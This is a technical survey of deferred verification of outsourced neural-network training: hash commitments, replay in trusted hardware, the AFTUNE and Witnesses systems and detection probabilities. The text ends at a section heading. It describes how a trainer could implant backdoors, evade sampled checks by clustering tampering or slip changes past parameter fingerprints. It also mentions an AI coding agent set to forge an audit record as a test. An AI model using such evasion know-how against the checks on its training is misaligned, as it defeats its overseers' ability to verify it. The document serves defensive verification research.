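# Deferred and asynchronous verification of training computations

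## What deferred verification is and why training needs it

Deferred verification is a way of checking that someone who trained a machine-learning model for others (the trainer) carried out the agreed computation. The trainer works at close to normal speed and hands over a short fingerprint of each step along the way. The party that checks the work (the verifier) later picks some of those steps, reruns them and compares the results. The trainer does not wait for these checks, which is why some papers call the process asynchronous verification. As a result, a bad step can go unnoticed for a while, and may never be noticed if the verifier doesn't pick it.

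The need for deferred verification comes mostly from cloud computing. A company that wants a large language model adapted to its own data (fine-tuned) often uploads the data to a provider, pays for a set amount of training and uses the result through an interface. It never sees the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a client has no evidence linking the model it receives to the work it paid for. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) starts from scientific publishing, where reviewers lack the resources to repeat the training runs behind the papers they judge.

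### A training step and what counts as tampering

Training a neural network is a long chain of small corrections. At each step the trainer takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model is on them and shifts the parameters in a direction that reduces the error. The rule that turns the measured error into a shift is the optimizer, and many optimizers carry numbers of their own from one step to the next, such as a running average of past corrections (momentum). Parameters and optimizer numbers together make up the training state. Write Sₜ for the training state before step t, Bₜ for the batch and rₜ for the random seed that fixes any element of chance in the step. One step is then a function:

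Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Bₜ, rₜ)

F stands for everything the parties settled in advance: the model's architecture, the measure of error, the optimizer, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) defines a training step as a function from weights and data to new weights, and lists random seeds and optimizer data among what the trainer must record. Liu and Sharma make the optimizer state an explicit input to the training step.

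A verifier needs the optimizer state to check a training step, as a model with a single parameter shows. Suppose the parameter is 2, the momentum is 0.5, and the batch holds one example with input 1 and correct answer 3. The model multiplies its input by the parameter, so it predicts 2. If the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, its slope with respect to the parameter is −1. With a momentum factor of 0.9, the new momentum is 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new parameter is 2 − 0.1 × (−0.55) = 2.055. A verifier who knew the parameter and the example but assumed zero momentum would compute 2.1 and accuse an honest trainer of cheating.

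Tampering here means that the recorded result of a step differs from what F gives on the agreed inputs. The crudest form is skipping work. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained once on 50,000, a sixth of the work. A trainer can also substitute other data for the agreed batch, start from a cheaper model than the one in the contract, or overwrite the updated parameters directly. Substituting data or altering updates can implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Jin and colleagues also describe an employee who adds trigger examples to the training set and deletes them after training. Testing the finished model seldom shows whether training was tampered with, because, as *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) notes, a backdoored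 model scores about as well on clean test data as an honestly trained one.

Some harms fall outside this definition. If the agreed data set already contains poisoned examples, a trainer who uses it faithfully passes every check. Berghoff states that his procedure establishes which data went into training, and that someone still has to inspect it.

### Hashes, commitments, replay and trusted hardware

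A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes whether the input is one number or a hundred gigabytes of parameters. The same input always gives the same string, but changing a single value from 2.055 to 2.056 gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

This last property lets a hash serve as a commitment. In the example above, the trainer sends the verifier the hash of the pair (2.055, −0.55) as soon as the step ends. If the verifier asks for the state a week later, the trainer has to produce the same two numbers, since any other pair would give a different hash. The commitment doesn't show that the numbers are correct, however, because a trainer who wrote down 2.3 could commit to that value just as easily.

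A Merkle tree, or hash tree, combines many commitments into one. For four training steps with hashes h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₃, the trainer hashes h₀ with h₁ to get h₀₁, and h₂ with h₃ to get h₂₃. It then hashes h₀₁ with h₂₃ to get a single root, which it signs and hands over. To prove later that h₂ belongs to the tree, the trainer supplies h₃ and h₀₁. The verifier hashes h₂ with h₃, hashes h₀₁ with the result, and checks that the outcome matches the root. A proof needs two extra hashes for a tree of four steps and only 20 for a tree of about a million, because each added level adds one hash to the proof but doubles the number of steps the tree can hold.

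The verifier checks whether a committed state is correct by replaying the step that produced it. It takes the step's recorded inputs, here (2, 0.5) and the example (1, 3), checks them against their commitments and applies F again. If it gets 2.055 where the trainer committed to 2.3, the trainer has to account for the difference. Real replays seldom match to the last digit because different processors round differently, so the verifier normally accepts differences within a small tolerance.

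Replay needs a machine that both sides trust, which is hard to arrange when the trainer won't let the parameters leave its data centre. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, or alter without being detected. It can also produce a signed statement identifying the program running inside it. To check step 40, for example, a client has the trainer's server run the replay program inside a TEE and uses the signed statement to confirm that it is the right program. The TEE loads the committed state for step 40, replays the step and returns "pass" or "fail". The client never sees the parameters, and the trainer cannot change the result. This assumes that the TEE is secure, and Jin and colleagues treat attacks on it as out of scope.

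### Why training cannot wait for its checks

Blocking verification, the simplest arrangement, checks each training step before the next one starts, so no bad step feeds into a later one. But waiting for each check slows training, and TEEs make the delay worse because they are slow and have little memory. The largest TEE available on the platform Jin and colleagues used held 16 gigabytes, while the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model take up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes each.

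They also measured how much longer checking takes than training. On graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, the 14-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-14B processed 2,048 examples in 114.9 seconds. With 16 examples per batch, that is 128 steps of about 0.9 seconds each. Checking one full step on an ordinary processor took 318.8 seconds, roughly 355 times as long, and they estimate that a TEE would take 1.5 to 2 times as long as the ordinary processor.

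If a step takes c seconds to run and v seconds to check, a blocking run spends c + v seconds on each step and slows down by a factor of 1 + v/c. With the measured figures, a job of under two minutes would take more than eleven hours. If each step is checked with a probability p of 1%, the average step takes c + pv, about 4.1 seconds, and the run takes four and a half times as long as it would without checks. If the verifier's hardware were as fast as the trainer's, checking every step would only halve the run's speed, but such a verifier could have trained the model itself.

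Adding machines does little to speed up a blocking run. Each step takes the previous step's result as its input, so only one step is ever waiting for a check, and at best the machines can divide that step among them. Commitments remove this constraint for the verifier. Once the trainer has recorded and committed to the state before step 90, a machine can replay step 90 without replaying the 89 steps before it, and 128 machines could check all 128 steps in the time one machine needs for one. Deferral by itself saves the trainer's time but doesn't reduce the total machine time the verifier needs. A full check still takes eleven hours of machine time, which only sampling can reduce.

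When verification is deferred, the only extra work left for the trainer is recording. Liu and Sharma report that training a model of about two billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with their system as without it, when 1% of steps were checked.

### The four moments of a checked step

For each checked step, the trainer executes the step and commits to the result. It may then learn that the verifier has selected the step, and it finally receives a verdict. The verification latency is the time from commitment to verdict. Sampling works only if the trainer commits before it can learn which steps are selected, because otherwise it could run those steps honestly and cheat on the rest.

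Designs differ in how far apart they place the later moments. An online audit selects and replays steps during training. Liu and Sharma's online system commits to the data batch, runs the update, signs the record of the result and appends it to a chain of earlier records. It issues the challenge for that update only when the next update starts. If the challenge does not select the update, the system frees the memory that held the old state. Otherwise, the replay proceeds separately from the main run. An offline audit selects steps only after the trainer has submitted every commitment of the run.

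This example compares the designs on the same timescale, using a run of 100,000 steps that lasts about 25 hours at the speed Jin and colleagues measured. It assumes that step 1,000 is bad, committing takes no time, a replay takes 318.8 seconds, and a machine is free when the verifier needs one.

| | Blocking check | Online audit | Offline audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of step 1,000 | on commitment | soon after commitment, as later steps run | after step 100,000 |
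| Start of step 1,001 | after the verdict | at once | at once |
| Shortest latency | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | nearly 25 hours |
| Later steps built on the bad one by then | none | about 355 | all 99,000 |
| What the trainer can observe during the run | every pause | traces of checking activity | nothing |

Jin and colleagues prefer offline audits wherever feasible because, as the last row shows, a trainer who watches the checking can learn something about how often and where the verifier looks. An online audit also loses its advantage on short jobs. In the 128-step run they timed, even a check begun right after the first step would have produced its result more than three minutes after training ended.

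### Whether, how soon, and at what cost

A tampered step raises three separate questions: whether the verifier catches it, how soon, and what has happened in the meantime. They have different answers and need different remedies.

The chance of catching tampering depends on the check probability p, the number k of tampered steps and the smallest difference the replay can detect. Latency does not affect this chance, except when a long-running online audit reveals patterns in which steps it checks. If the trainer corrupts only step 1,000 and the verifier selects each step with a probability of 1%, there is a 99% chance that the corrupted step will not be replayed, however fast the verifier works.

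Checking later steps does not make up for missing a corrupted one. In the one-parameter example, suppose the trainer records 2.3 instead of 2.055 and then continues honestly. The next step and its replay both start from 2.3, so they agree. Every later state depends on the false one, yet k is still 1. Jin and colleagues accept that when a corrupted part of the run is not selected for checking, its damage remains and its committed values become the starting point for checking its neighbours. Further tampering elsewhere can still be detected.

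The timing of a verdict matters because people may act on the model before it arrives. In the 25-hour run, a failed check would mean about 355 steps of wasted computing under the online audit, and nearly the whole run under the offline audit. The loss is limited to that computing as long as nobody relies on the model. If the client has already deployed the model or paid for it, the verdict comes too late to prevent the harm. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues address this by having the TEE sign the finished model only if it has found no violation, so a user who insists on the signature never uses a model that failed a check. The signature does not rule out tampering that the checks missed.

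### From memory checking to neural networks

The idea of letting errors stand for a while in exchange for cheaper checks is older than modern machine learning. Blum, Evans and colleagues (1991), in *Checking the correctness of memories*, considered a user who keeps data in a large memory that an adversary may control and has only a small reliable memory of their own. They distinguished two kinds of checker. An online checker vouches for each answer before the user receives it, whereas an offline checker reports only at the end of a long sequence of operations whether anything went wrong. (The words have since shifted. An online memory checker corresponds to blocking verification of training, and an online audit gives no such assurance.)

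Offline checkers need considerably fewer memory queries than online ones. Dwork, Naor and colleagues explain in *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* that online checkers use a tree to catch a server that returns an old but once valid copy of the data, so the number of queries per request grows with the logarithm of the database size. Their offline checker needs only a constant number on average. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa later proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that checkers which must give an answer for every operation cannot avoid this logarithmic growth. In *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, Clarke, Gassend and colleagues strengthened the offline scheme against active attackers and proposed a hybrid of online and offline checking for file systems and databases. Deferral suits memory well because a program may read and write millions of times before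 it does anything irreversible, such as signing a certificate, and one check just before that point is enough.

Offline memory checkers cover every operation and, with high probability, miss no error. Sampling came from separate work on outsourced computation. Jin and colleagues trace it to Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, who in 1999 used random spot checks to find remote machines that skipped their tasks or invented results, and to Sarmenta, who in 2001 applied the idea to volunteer computing by mixing in tasks with known answers.

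Researchers brought both ideas to neural network training in 2020. In May, Berghoff described how a trainer could commit to checkpoints in a hash tree and let a verifier replay randomly chosen stretches between them after training. In October, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues presented a system in which a TEE queued randomly chosen steps and replayed them while the GPU continued training. They called it the first of its kind. That claim covers random checks of individual training steps inside a TEE, so it doesn't conflict with Berghoff's earlier proposal.

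## Committing to training steps without stopping the run

### What a later replay needs

A commitment helps the verifier only if it fixes everything that goes into a step. Take the one-parameter model again, whose step should lead from (2, 0.5) to (2.055, −0.55). Suppose the trainer has recorded a parameter of 2.3 instead. When the verifier asks why, the trainer can blame any quantity that it never committed to:

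| Left out of the commitment | What the trainer can claim later | Recorded result that the claim explains |
|---|---|---|
| Update program | the learning rate was 0.545, not 0.1 | (2.3, −0.55) |
| Batch | the correct answer was 5.45, not 3 | (2.3, −3) |
| Parameter before the step | it was 2.272, not 2 | (2.3, −0.278) |
| Momentum before the step | it was −2.22, not 0.5 | (2.3, −3) |

Each claim makes the replay agree with the record. A trainer that never committed to the state after the step needs no claim, because it can run the step honestly when the verifier asks and hand over the result, 2.055.

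Real training has more state to record. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tune language models with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter. Their checkpoints hold both averages, the optimizer's step counter, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. As with the momentum, leaving any of these out can make an honest trainer fail the check. Xia and colleagues also tested their record with some bindings removed. Without a fingerprint of the training specification, a trainer could swap the base model unnoticed. Without a hash of each batch, it could train on batches it had never committed to, and without a hash of the checkpoint, it could forge the last block's checkpoint.

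The random seed has to be fixed, because otherwise a trainer can try many seeds and keep the run that suits it. But the same seed can still produce different random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain this in *OPEN-1B*, their account of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose training steps anyone can replay. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different sequences from the same seed, and on a single GPU the draws depend on how the chip divides the work. They therefore compute the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so that the hardware makes no difference.

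The order of the data raises a similar problem. Conventional data loaders produce different batches when the number of GPUs changes, so a verifier with one GPU would replay the wrong examples. Donaghy and colleagues define the whole training set as one numbered sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). With R GPUs, GPU number r takes the windows whose numbers leave remainder r when divided by R. A verifier with one GPU processes the same windows in order.

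Like the learning rate, the update program must be held fixed, because a program can carry data inside it. One that contained an undeclared training set could train the model on that set regardless of the batch it received. Liu and Sharma therefore export the compiled update from the machine-learning frameworks JAX or PyTorch. The exported program keeps no memory between calls, so parameters, optimizer state and batch are its only changing inputs. Their system measures the program's size, signs the program and uses the same copy for every replay.

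### Linking the steps together

Even complete commitments to single steps don't show that each step starts where the previous one ended. A trainer could finish step 1,000 honestly at 2.055 and start step 1,001 from 2.3, and both steps would pass a replay. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the state after each step has the same hash as the state before the next. Berghoff also puts the number of steps since the start of training into the hash tree beside each checkpoint, which stops a trainer from passing off one stretch of the run as another.

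The first commitment in the chain must be to something the trainer didn't choose for that particular run. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish a hash of its base model before it signs any fine-tuning contract, when it cannot yet prepare a model against a particular client. The client hashes its own training data, and the rest of the record depends on these two hashes.

Although the provider computes all the other hashes itself, Jin and colleagues argue that each hash has to be consistent with its neighbours. If the provider commits to a false state after step 1,000, replaying that step from the state before it exposes the mismatch. Replaying step 999 checks that earlier state in the same way, and so on back to the published base model. The argument is complete only if the verifier checks every link. With sampling, the verifier relies on the risk of selection to deter the provider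 from falsifying the links that go unchecked.

### Recording only the edges of blocks

The simplest record would keep the full training state after every step. For the 128-step run of Qwen3-14B, that takes 28 gigabytes per step, or about 3.6 terabytes in all. Earlier designs saved less often. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) gives the size of the record as (ES/k)|W|, where E is the number of passes over the data, S the steps per pass, k the number of steps between saves and |W| the size of one copy of the parameters. Saving every eighth step would cut the 3.6 terabytes to 448 gigabytes, but the model would still be too large for a TEE.

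AFTUNE, the system of Jin and colleagues, solves this by dividing the model, as well as the run, into parts. A neural network processes a batch layer by layer. Each layer turns the output of the layer below (its activations) into input for the layer above. The error then travels back down, and each layer receives a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how its output should change. To compute its own update, a layer needs only its parameters and optimizer state, the activations from below and the gradient from above, so anyone who holds these can replay the layer without the rest of the network.

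AFTUNE groups neighbouring layers into layer blocks and consecutive steps into step blocks, so that the run becomes a grid. Take a model of 40 layers that trains for 128 steps, with four layers and eight steps to a block. The grid has 10 × 16 = 160 blocks. The provider then records each block as follows:

1. At the start of the block, it hashes the parameters and optimizer state of the four layers.
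2. In each of the eight steps, it saves and hashes the activations and gradients at the bottom and top edges of the block.
3. At the end of the block, it hashes the parameters and optimizer state again.
4. It sends the hashes to the client and keeps the data in its own storage.

AFTUNE does not record anything inside the block, because a replay can regenerate it. Adjacent blocks share an edge, since the output of one is the input of the next, so in the example AFTUNE hashes 11 edges per step instead of 20.

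Hashing such large arrays from start to end on one processor core would hold up training. AFTUNE cuts each array into chunks, which for Qwen3-14B contain 4,096 numbers each. The GPU hashes all the chunks at the same time, and the ordinary processor then hashes the list of results:

H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

Here h₀ to hₘ₋₁ are the hashes of the m chunks, and ‖ means joining them end to end. The 14 billion parameters make up about 3.4 million chunks, so the processor reads about 109 megabytes of hashes instead of 28 gigabytes of parameters. Changing any chunk, or the order of the chunks, still changes the final hash.

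Jin and colleagues timed the system on 2,048 training examples with blocks of three sizes. For comparison, they also recorded whole steps without dividing the layers:

| What the provider records | Training time | Overhead | Storage | TEE time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 114.9 s | – | – | – |
| Blocks of 2 layers × 4 steps | 146.6 s | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| Blocks of 4 layers × 8 steps | 134.9 s | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
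| Blocks of 4 layers × 16 steps | 128.1 s | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |
| Whole steps | 188.3 s | 64% | 552.9 GB | does not fit |

Larger blocks have fewer edges, so they slow training less and take up less storage. They also shorten a complete check. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, which gives 640 of the smallest blocks or 80 of the largest. If every block takes the time measured for its size, checking all of them needs about 5.3 hours of TEE time with the smallest blocks and 2.7 hours with the largest. However, larger blocks make the client's checks less precise. Each one takes up more of the TEE's memory and accumulates more rounding error during replay. The client also has fewer blocks to sample, which makes a small amount of tampering easier to miss.

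The storage figures already include a saving. AFTUNE can skip the full copy of parameters and optimizer state at most block boundaries and rebuild a missing copy from an earlier one when the client wants to check a block. The total is then

storage = (⌈T/B_S⌉ / I_C) × (|θ| + |s|) + (⌈L/B_L⌉ + 1) × T × (|x| + |∇x|)

where T is the number of steps, L the number of layers, B_S and B_L the steps and layers per block, and I_C the number of step blocks between saved copies. |θ| and |s| are the sizes of the parameters and optimizer state, and |x| and |∇x| those of the activations and gradients at one edge. In the tests I_C was 8. Going from 8 to 16 steps per block should then cut the saved copies from two to one and free 28 gigabytes, and the measured difference is 27.5. Rebuilding took between 13.0 seconds for the smallest blocks and 39.8 seconds for the largest in the worst case. The rebuilt state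 has to match the committed hash exactly, so the provider needs the same hardware and software and operations that always give the same result. Where a layer has no such operation, AFTUNE gives it a block of its own and saves every copy.

The 11% figure comes from favourable conditions, because these tests used plain stochastic gradient descent, which has little or nothing to store between steps. Qwen3-14B didn't fit on the GPU with AdamW. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, in blocks of four layers and eight steps, switching to AdamW raised the overhead from 21% to 33% and the TEE time per block from 48.2 to 83.0 seconds. Even with deferral, training stops until the GPU has finished hashing, which typically caused most of the slowdown.

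Storage also adds up on longer jobs. Three passes over 100,000 examples would require the provider to store about 26 terabytes, even with the largest blocks. Training fewer parameters doesn't help much. Jin and colleagues also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only small matrices added to it. Qwen3-14B still needed about 151 gigabytes per 2,048 examples, because the activations and gradients at the block edges are as large as before.

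A trainer can delete more if the verifier selects steps earlier. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) divides the run into short segments. For each segment, the trainer records the starting parameters, the optimizer state, the state of any random changes to the training data, the batch order and the final parameters. At the end of each pass over the data, the trainer publishes a single hash-tree root for all the segments of that pass. The verifier then draws a sample of segments, and the trainer deletes the rest. In tests on models with only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, this cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping everything. However, selection begins before training ends, so if the total number of draws is fixed in advance, a trainer who counts them knows how many are left.

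### Fingerprinting every step

AFTUNE saves time by recording fewer places. Liu and Sharma record every step and make each record cheaper. Their system, Witnesses, opens a run with a root record that contains a single-use number, hashes of the initial state and the update program, and a public key for checking signatures. Each step then adds an update record, in this order:

1. Before the update, the system records a fingerprint of the parameters, a hash of the optimizer state and two hashes of the batch.
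2. After the update, it records the fingerprint and hash of the new state.
3. From these entries it computes a number that decides whether the step is selected.
4. If the step is selected, it adds the outcome of the replay.
5. If the trainer wants to release the model as it stands, it adds a full hash of the parameters and a few sampled values.

One of the two hashes of the batch is an ordinary hash that fixes the batch's contents. The other covers every run of consecutive tokens of a chosen length, so that someone can later search the record for a particular text, such as a question from a test set, without seeing the rest of the data.

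The parameter fingerprint is a projection that condenses each row of a parameter matrix into a few weighted sums. For example, a row of three parameters, (1, 2, 3), with fixed weights (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) has the weighted sum 2/3 + 4/3 + 1 = 3. Changing only one parameter changes the sum. To hide an increase in the first parameter, the trainer has to adjust another as well, for instance by moving to (2, 1, 3), which also gives 3. Liu and Sharma prove that if the weights are random and each row has l weighted sums, a change that leaves every sum the same must alter at least l + 1 parameters in that row. If a row of 4,096 parameters has 41 sums, about 1% of its length, a hidden change must alter at least 42 parameters. The system then hashes the sums into a single value.

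This is a weaker commitment than a hash of the parameters themselves. Many rows share the same sums, and because the weights are public, a trainer can work out which. Liu and Sharma address this gap with the replay, which compares one randomly chosen parameter in each selected step. They argue that a hidden change has to spread over many parameters, which makes it easier to find by sampling. In the example, however, such a change could leave 99% of the row untouched, so a single sampled parameter would usually miss it. Still, in their experiments the fingerprint caught all the changes they had optimized to evade it. The gap doesn't affect released checkpoints in the same way, because the record also contains a full hash of those.

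The system treats the optimizer state differently because it only has to establish that the state didn't change between the end of one step and the start of the next. It reads each stored number as an integer, scrambles its bits with a secret value and multiplies the result by a secret odd number. It adds up the products and keeps the last 32 bits. Scrambling and odd multiplication preserve the lowest bit in which two numbers differ, and the random multiplier spreads the bits above it evenly. In the worst case, where two states differ only in the highest usable bit, one round gives them the same hash with probability ½. With T independent rounds the probability falls to 2⁻ᵀ, which is below one in a million for 20 rounds. The system draws new secrets for every state and discards them afterwards. A trainer who doesn't know them cannot search for a second state with the same hash.

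Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, the public key for the next record and a signature. The system signs each record with a different secret key, computes the next key from the current one and discards the old key. To rewrite the record for step 1,000, a trainer would need a key that no longer exists, and the new record would not match the hash stored in the record for step 1,001.

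All this depends on secrets staying secret on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma put them in an attesting program, a small virtual machine whose code they scrambled to make it hard for outsiders to read. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the record. The program also shares a Python environment with the trainer's own code, and they describe the protection against interference there as best-effort. They tested the arrangement by giving an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a record, and the agent failed. But they call this a minimal exercise, and a provider with money at stake would have more time and skill. For their formal proof, they replace the scrambled program with a slower one that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution.

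AFTUNE needs no such assumption while training runs. The provider computes the hashes on ordinary hardware, and the client relies on a TEE only when it checks a block. But AFTUNE stores hundreds of gigabytes for an audit that may come much later, whereas Witnesses determines early which states it can discard.

### Copying while the model trains

Deciding early reduces storage but uses more memory. A replay needs the old parameters and optimizer state, which training normally overwrites with the new ones. Keeping old and new copies of both, plus the update, would fill the accelerator's memory with five large arrays. Liu and Sharma avoid this in two ways.

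They copy the old optimizer state to the computer's main memory while the accelerator is already working on the step. Training doesn't wait for the copy to finish unless the system selects the step. They don't copy the old parameters at all. Since the new parameters are the old ones plus the update, subtracting the update recovers them. If the old parameter was 2 and the update was 0.055, the system computes 2.055 − 0.055. (With limited precision, such a subtraction can miss the old value in its last digits.)

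The rest of the work runs alongside training too. One program sends updates to the accelerator, and another signs the records and makes the selection. While the accelerator computes one step, the signing program can still be finishing the record of the previous step. A limit on the number of unfinished steps keeps them from filling the memory. The user can also choose to hold back new steps during a replay, which saves memory but slows training.

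Liu and Sharma tested their method on a model of 2.02 billion parameters split across two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown includes replays at a check probability of 1%, whereas AFTUNE's overhead excludes them. The set-up suited the method because the two GPUs spend part of each step exchanging data, and the copying can happen during that time. When a model half that size kept a single GPU fully busy, the method reduced the GPU's use of its computing capacity by less than 3%.

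### When hashing slows training

Published reports differ widely on how much hashing slows training. *Verde* (2025), which describes a protocol for settling disputes between trainers who ran the same job, calls hashing time negligible compared with training and notes that hashing can run in parallel. Xia and colleagues report that hashing the training state added at most 0.74% to the time of a step, and that committing and saving checkpoints added at most another 0.20%. Donaghy and colleagues, however, report that hashing the state after every step on six machines with eight GPUs each took about 6 seconds per step and cut throughput by 22%, from 217,400 to 169,400 tokens per second.

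The gap comes mainly from how much each system hashes and where. Xia and colleagues trained with LoRA, so only a small fraction of the model changes from step to step. Donaghy and colleagues trained all 1.6 billion parameters and moved the state from the GPUs to the host processor for hashing, which paused training. They expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of the delay. AFTUNE already hashes on the GPU and still loses 11% to 28% on Qwen3-14B, because it also has to hash activations and gradients in every step. A short hash of a small state therefore adds almost no overhead, but this may not hold for full training of a large model.

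Saving a checkpoint can also interrupt a run. Xia and colleagues reduced the pause from about 184 milliseconds to about 5.5 by copying the state into one of two buffers and letting a separate process write it to disk. By far their largest overhead came from making the GPU calculate in a fixed order so that a replay matches to the last digit, which lengthened each step by 13% to 77%.

### How often to save the state

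Saving more often costs time during training, while saving less often costs time when a check comes. If the last saved state is from step 96 and the verifier selects step 100, someone has to replay the steps in between before the check can start. Liu and Sharma express the trade-off as a formula. Let r be the number of saves per step, so that there are 1/r steps from one save to the next. A save costs γ, replaying one step costs ε, and the verifier selects a step with probability p. The selected step may come right after a save and need no extra replay, or it may be the last one before the next save and need 1/r − 1 extra steps. On average it needs half that number. The average cost per training step is therefore

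g(r) = γr + ½εp(1/r − 1)

The cost of checking the selected step itself doesn't appear, because it is the same for every r. To find the cheapest rate, set the derivative to zero:

g′(r) = γ − εp/(2r²) = 0, which gives r = √(εp/2γ)

The second derivative, εp/r³, is positive, so this is a minimum. Saving more than once per step has no benefit, so r is capped at 1. The cap applies when εp exceeds 2γ.

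The paper gives a different solution, √(εp/(2γ + εp)), which can't be right for this cost function because the derivative there is −εp/2 instead of zero. Saving slightly more often would still lower the cost. The table compares the two solutions when a save costs a tenth as much as replaying a step (γ = 0.1ε). The last column gives the lowest average cost as a percentage of the cost of replaying one step. Saving after every step would cost 10%.

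| Check probability p | Steps between saves, from the derivative | Steps between saves, as printed | Lowest cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.1 | 14.2 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 1 (capped) | 1.1 | 10% |

At a check probability of 1%, the best rate is one save about every 4.5 steps. In practice the trainer would save every four or five steps, and either gives an overhead of 4.0%. The misprint hardly matters here, but for a verifier who checks everything, the printed rate has 39% more overhead than saving after every step. Because of the square root, a verifier who checks a hundred times less often should save only ten times less often.

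The measurements by Xia and colleagues show how much the save interval depends on γ. Their replays of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 seconds per step. At p = 1%, the formula gives an interval of about 3.2 steps if each save stops training for 184 milliseconds, and one step if the pause is 5.5 milliseconds.

That advice leaves out disk space, which is not in the formula. A trainer who keeps saved states until an offline audit may run out of storage long before saving takes too much time. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash for every step but release a checkpoint only every 100 steps. To check the last step before a new checkpoint, an auditor must first replay the 99 steps before it.

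## Selecting the steps to check and calculating the chance of detection

After the trainer commits to its steps, the verifier chooses which ones to replay. The choice protects the verifier only if the trainer cannot predict it before committing. Learning the choice afterwards does not help the trainer, because it can no longer change what it recorded.

### The detection formula

Let a run have N steps, k of them tampered, and let the verifier draw n different steps at random. The first tampered step escapes if it is one of the N − n steps that the verifier did not draw, which has probability (N − n)/N. If it escapes, N − 1 steps remain, of which N − n − 1 are undrawn. The second tampered step then escapes with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all k:

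P(escape) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

If two of ten steps were tampered with and the verifier checks three at random, the chance that it misses both tampered steps is 7/10 × 6/9, or 46.7%. The chance that it detects the tampering is therefore 53.3%.

If p stands for n/N, the first factor is 1 − p and the later ones are slightly smaller. Using 1 − p for all of them gives an approximation:

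P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^k

In the small example this comes to 51%. The approximation is never higher than the true chance of detection, and it is exact if the verifier checks each step independently with probability p instead of drawing a fixed number of steps. For small p it is close to 1 − e^(−pk), so the result depends almost entirely on the product of p and k.

| Check probability p | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 458 |
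|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A verifier who wants a 99% chance of catching a single tampered step has to check 99% of the run. At the 318.8 seconds per step that Qwen3-14B took on an ordinary processor, checking that share of a 100,000-step run would take a year of machine time. Checking a random 1% would take less than four days and, if 458 steps had been tampered with, would give the same 99% chance of catching at least one of them.

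Jin and colleagues work through a run of 1,000 blocks in which the provider has tampered with 100 and the client checks ten. Multiplying over the draws is quicker here than multiplying over the tampered blocks and gives the same result. The first draw misses with probability 900/1,000, the second with 899/999, and so on to the tenth with 891/991. The product is 34.7%, so the client has a 65.3% chance of detecting the tampering. The approximation gives 63.4%. The chance is this high with ten checks only because the provider tampered with a tenth of the run. If it had tampered with one block, the same ten checks would find it 1% of the time.

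The choice between drawing a fixed number of steps and deciding separately whether to check each step matters more on short runs. In a run of 100,000 steps, separate decisions at 1% select about 1,000 steps, give or take 30. In the 128-step run that Jin and colleagues timed, they would select 1.28 steps on average and would have a 28% chance of selecting none. A client who draws a fixed number of steps always gets at least one check.

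The formula also assumes that a replay detects every tampered step it covers. If it detects tampering only with probability d, the verifier has to replace p with p × d. For example, if the check probability is 1% and replays miss half of all tampering, the effective probability is 0.5%.

### What k counts

Many systems sample groups of steps instead of single steps, and k is then the number of tampered groups. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into intervals of equal length and has a committee replay a random selection of them. Its cost estimates are for a run of one million steps, split into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps. In the following table, the detection figures come from the exact formula, and the last column comes from *OVIG*'s estimates for a committee of five.

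| Share of intervals checked | Intervals drawn | Detection with 1 tampered interval | Detection with 10 tampered intervals | Computation compared with an unchecked run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1% | 9.6% | 1.03 times |
| 5% | 25 | 5% | 40.4% | 1.14 times |
| 10% | 50 | 10% | 65.5% | 1.28 times |
| 15% | 75 | 15% | 80.6% | 1.42 times |

If a trainer tampers with 2,000 steps inside one interval, its chance of detection is the one given for a single tampered interval. If it spread the same 2,000 steps over all 500 intervals, the first interval drawn would expose it. A trainer who knows how the verifier groups the steps will therefore concentrate its tampering in few intervals. How small it can make k depends on what one tampered step can achieve.

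### Why a late check finds as much as an early one

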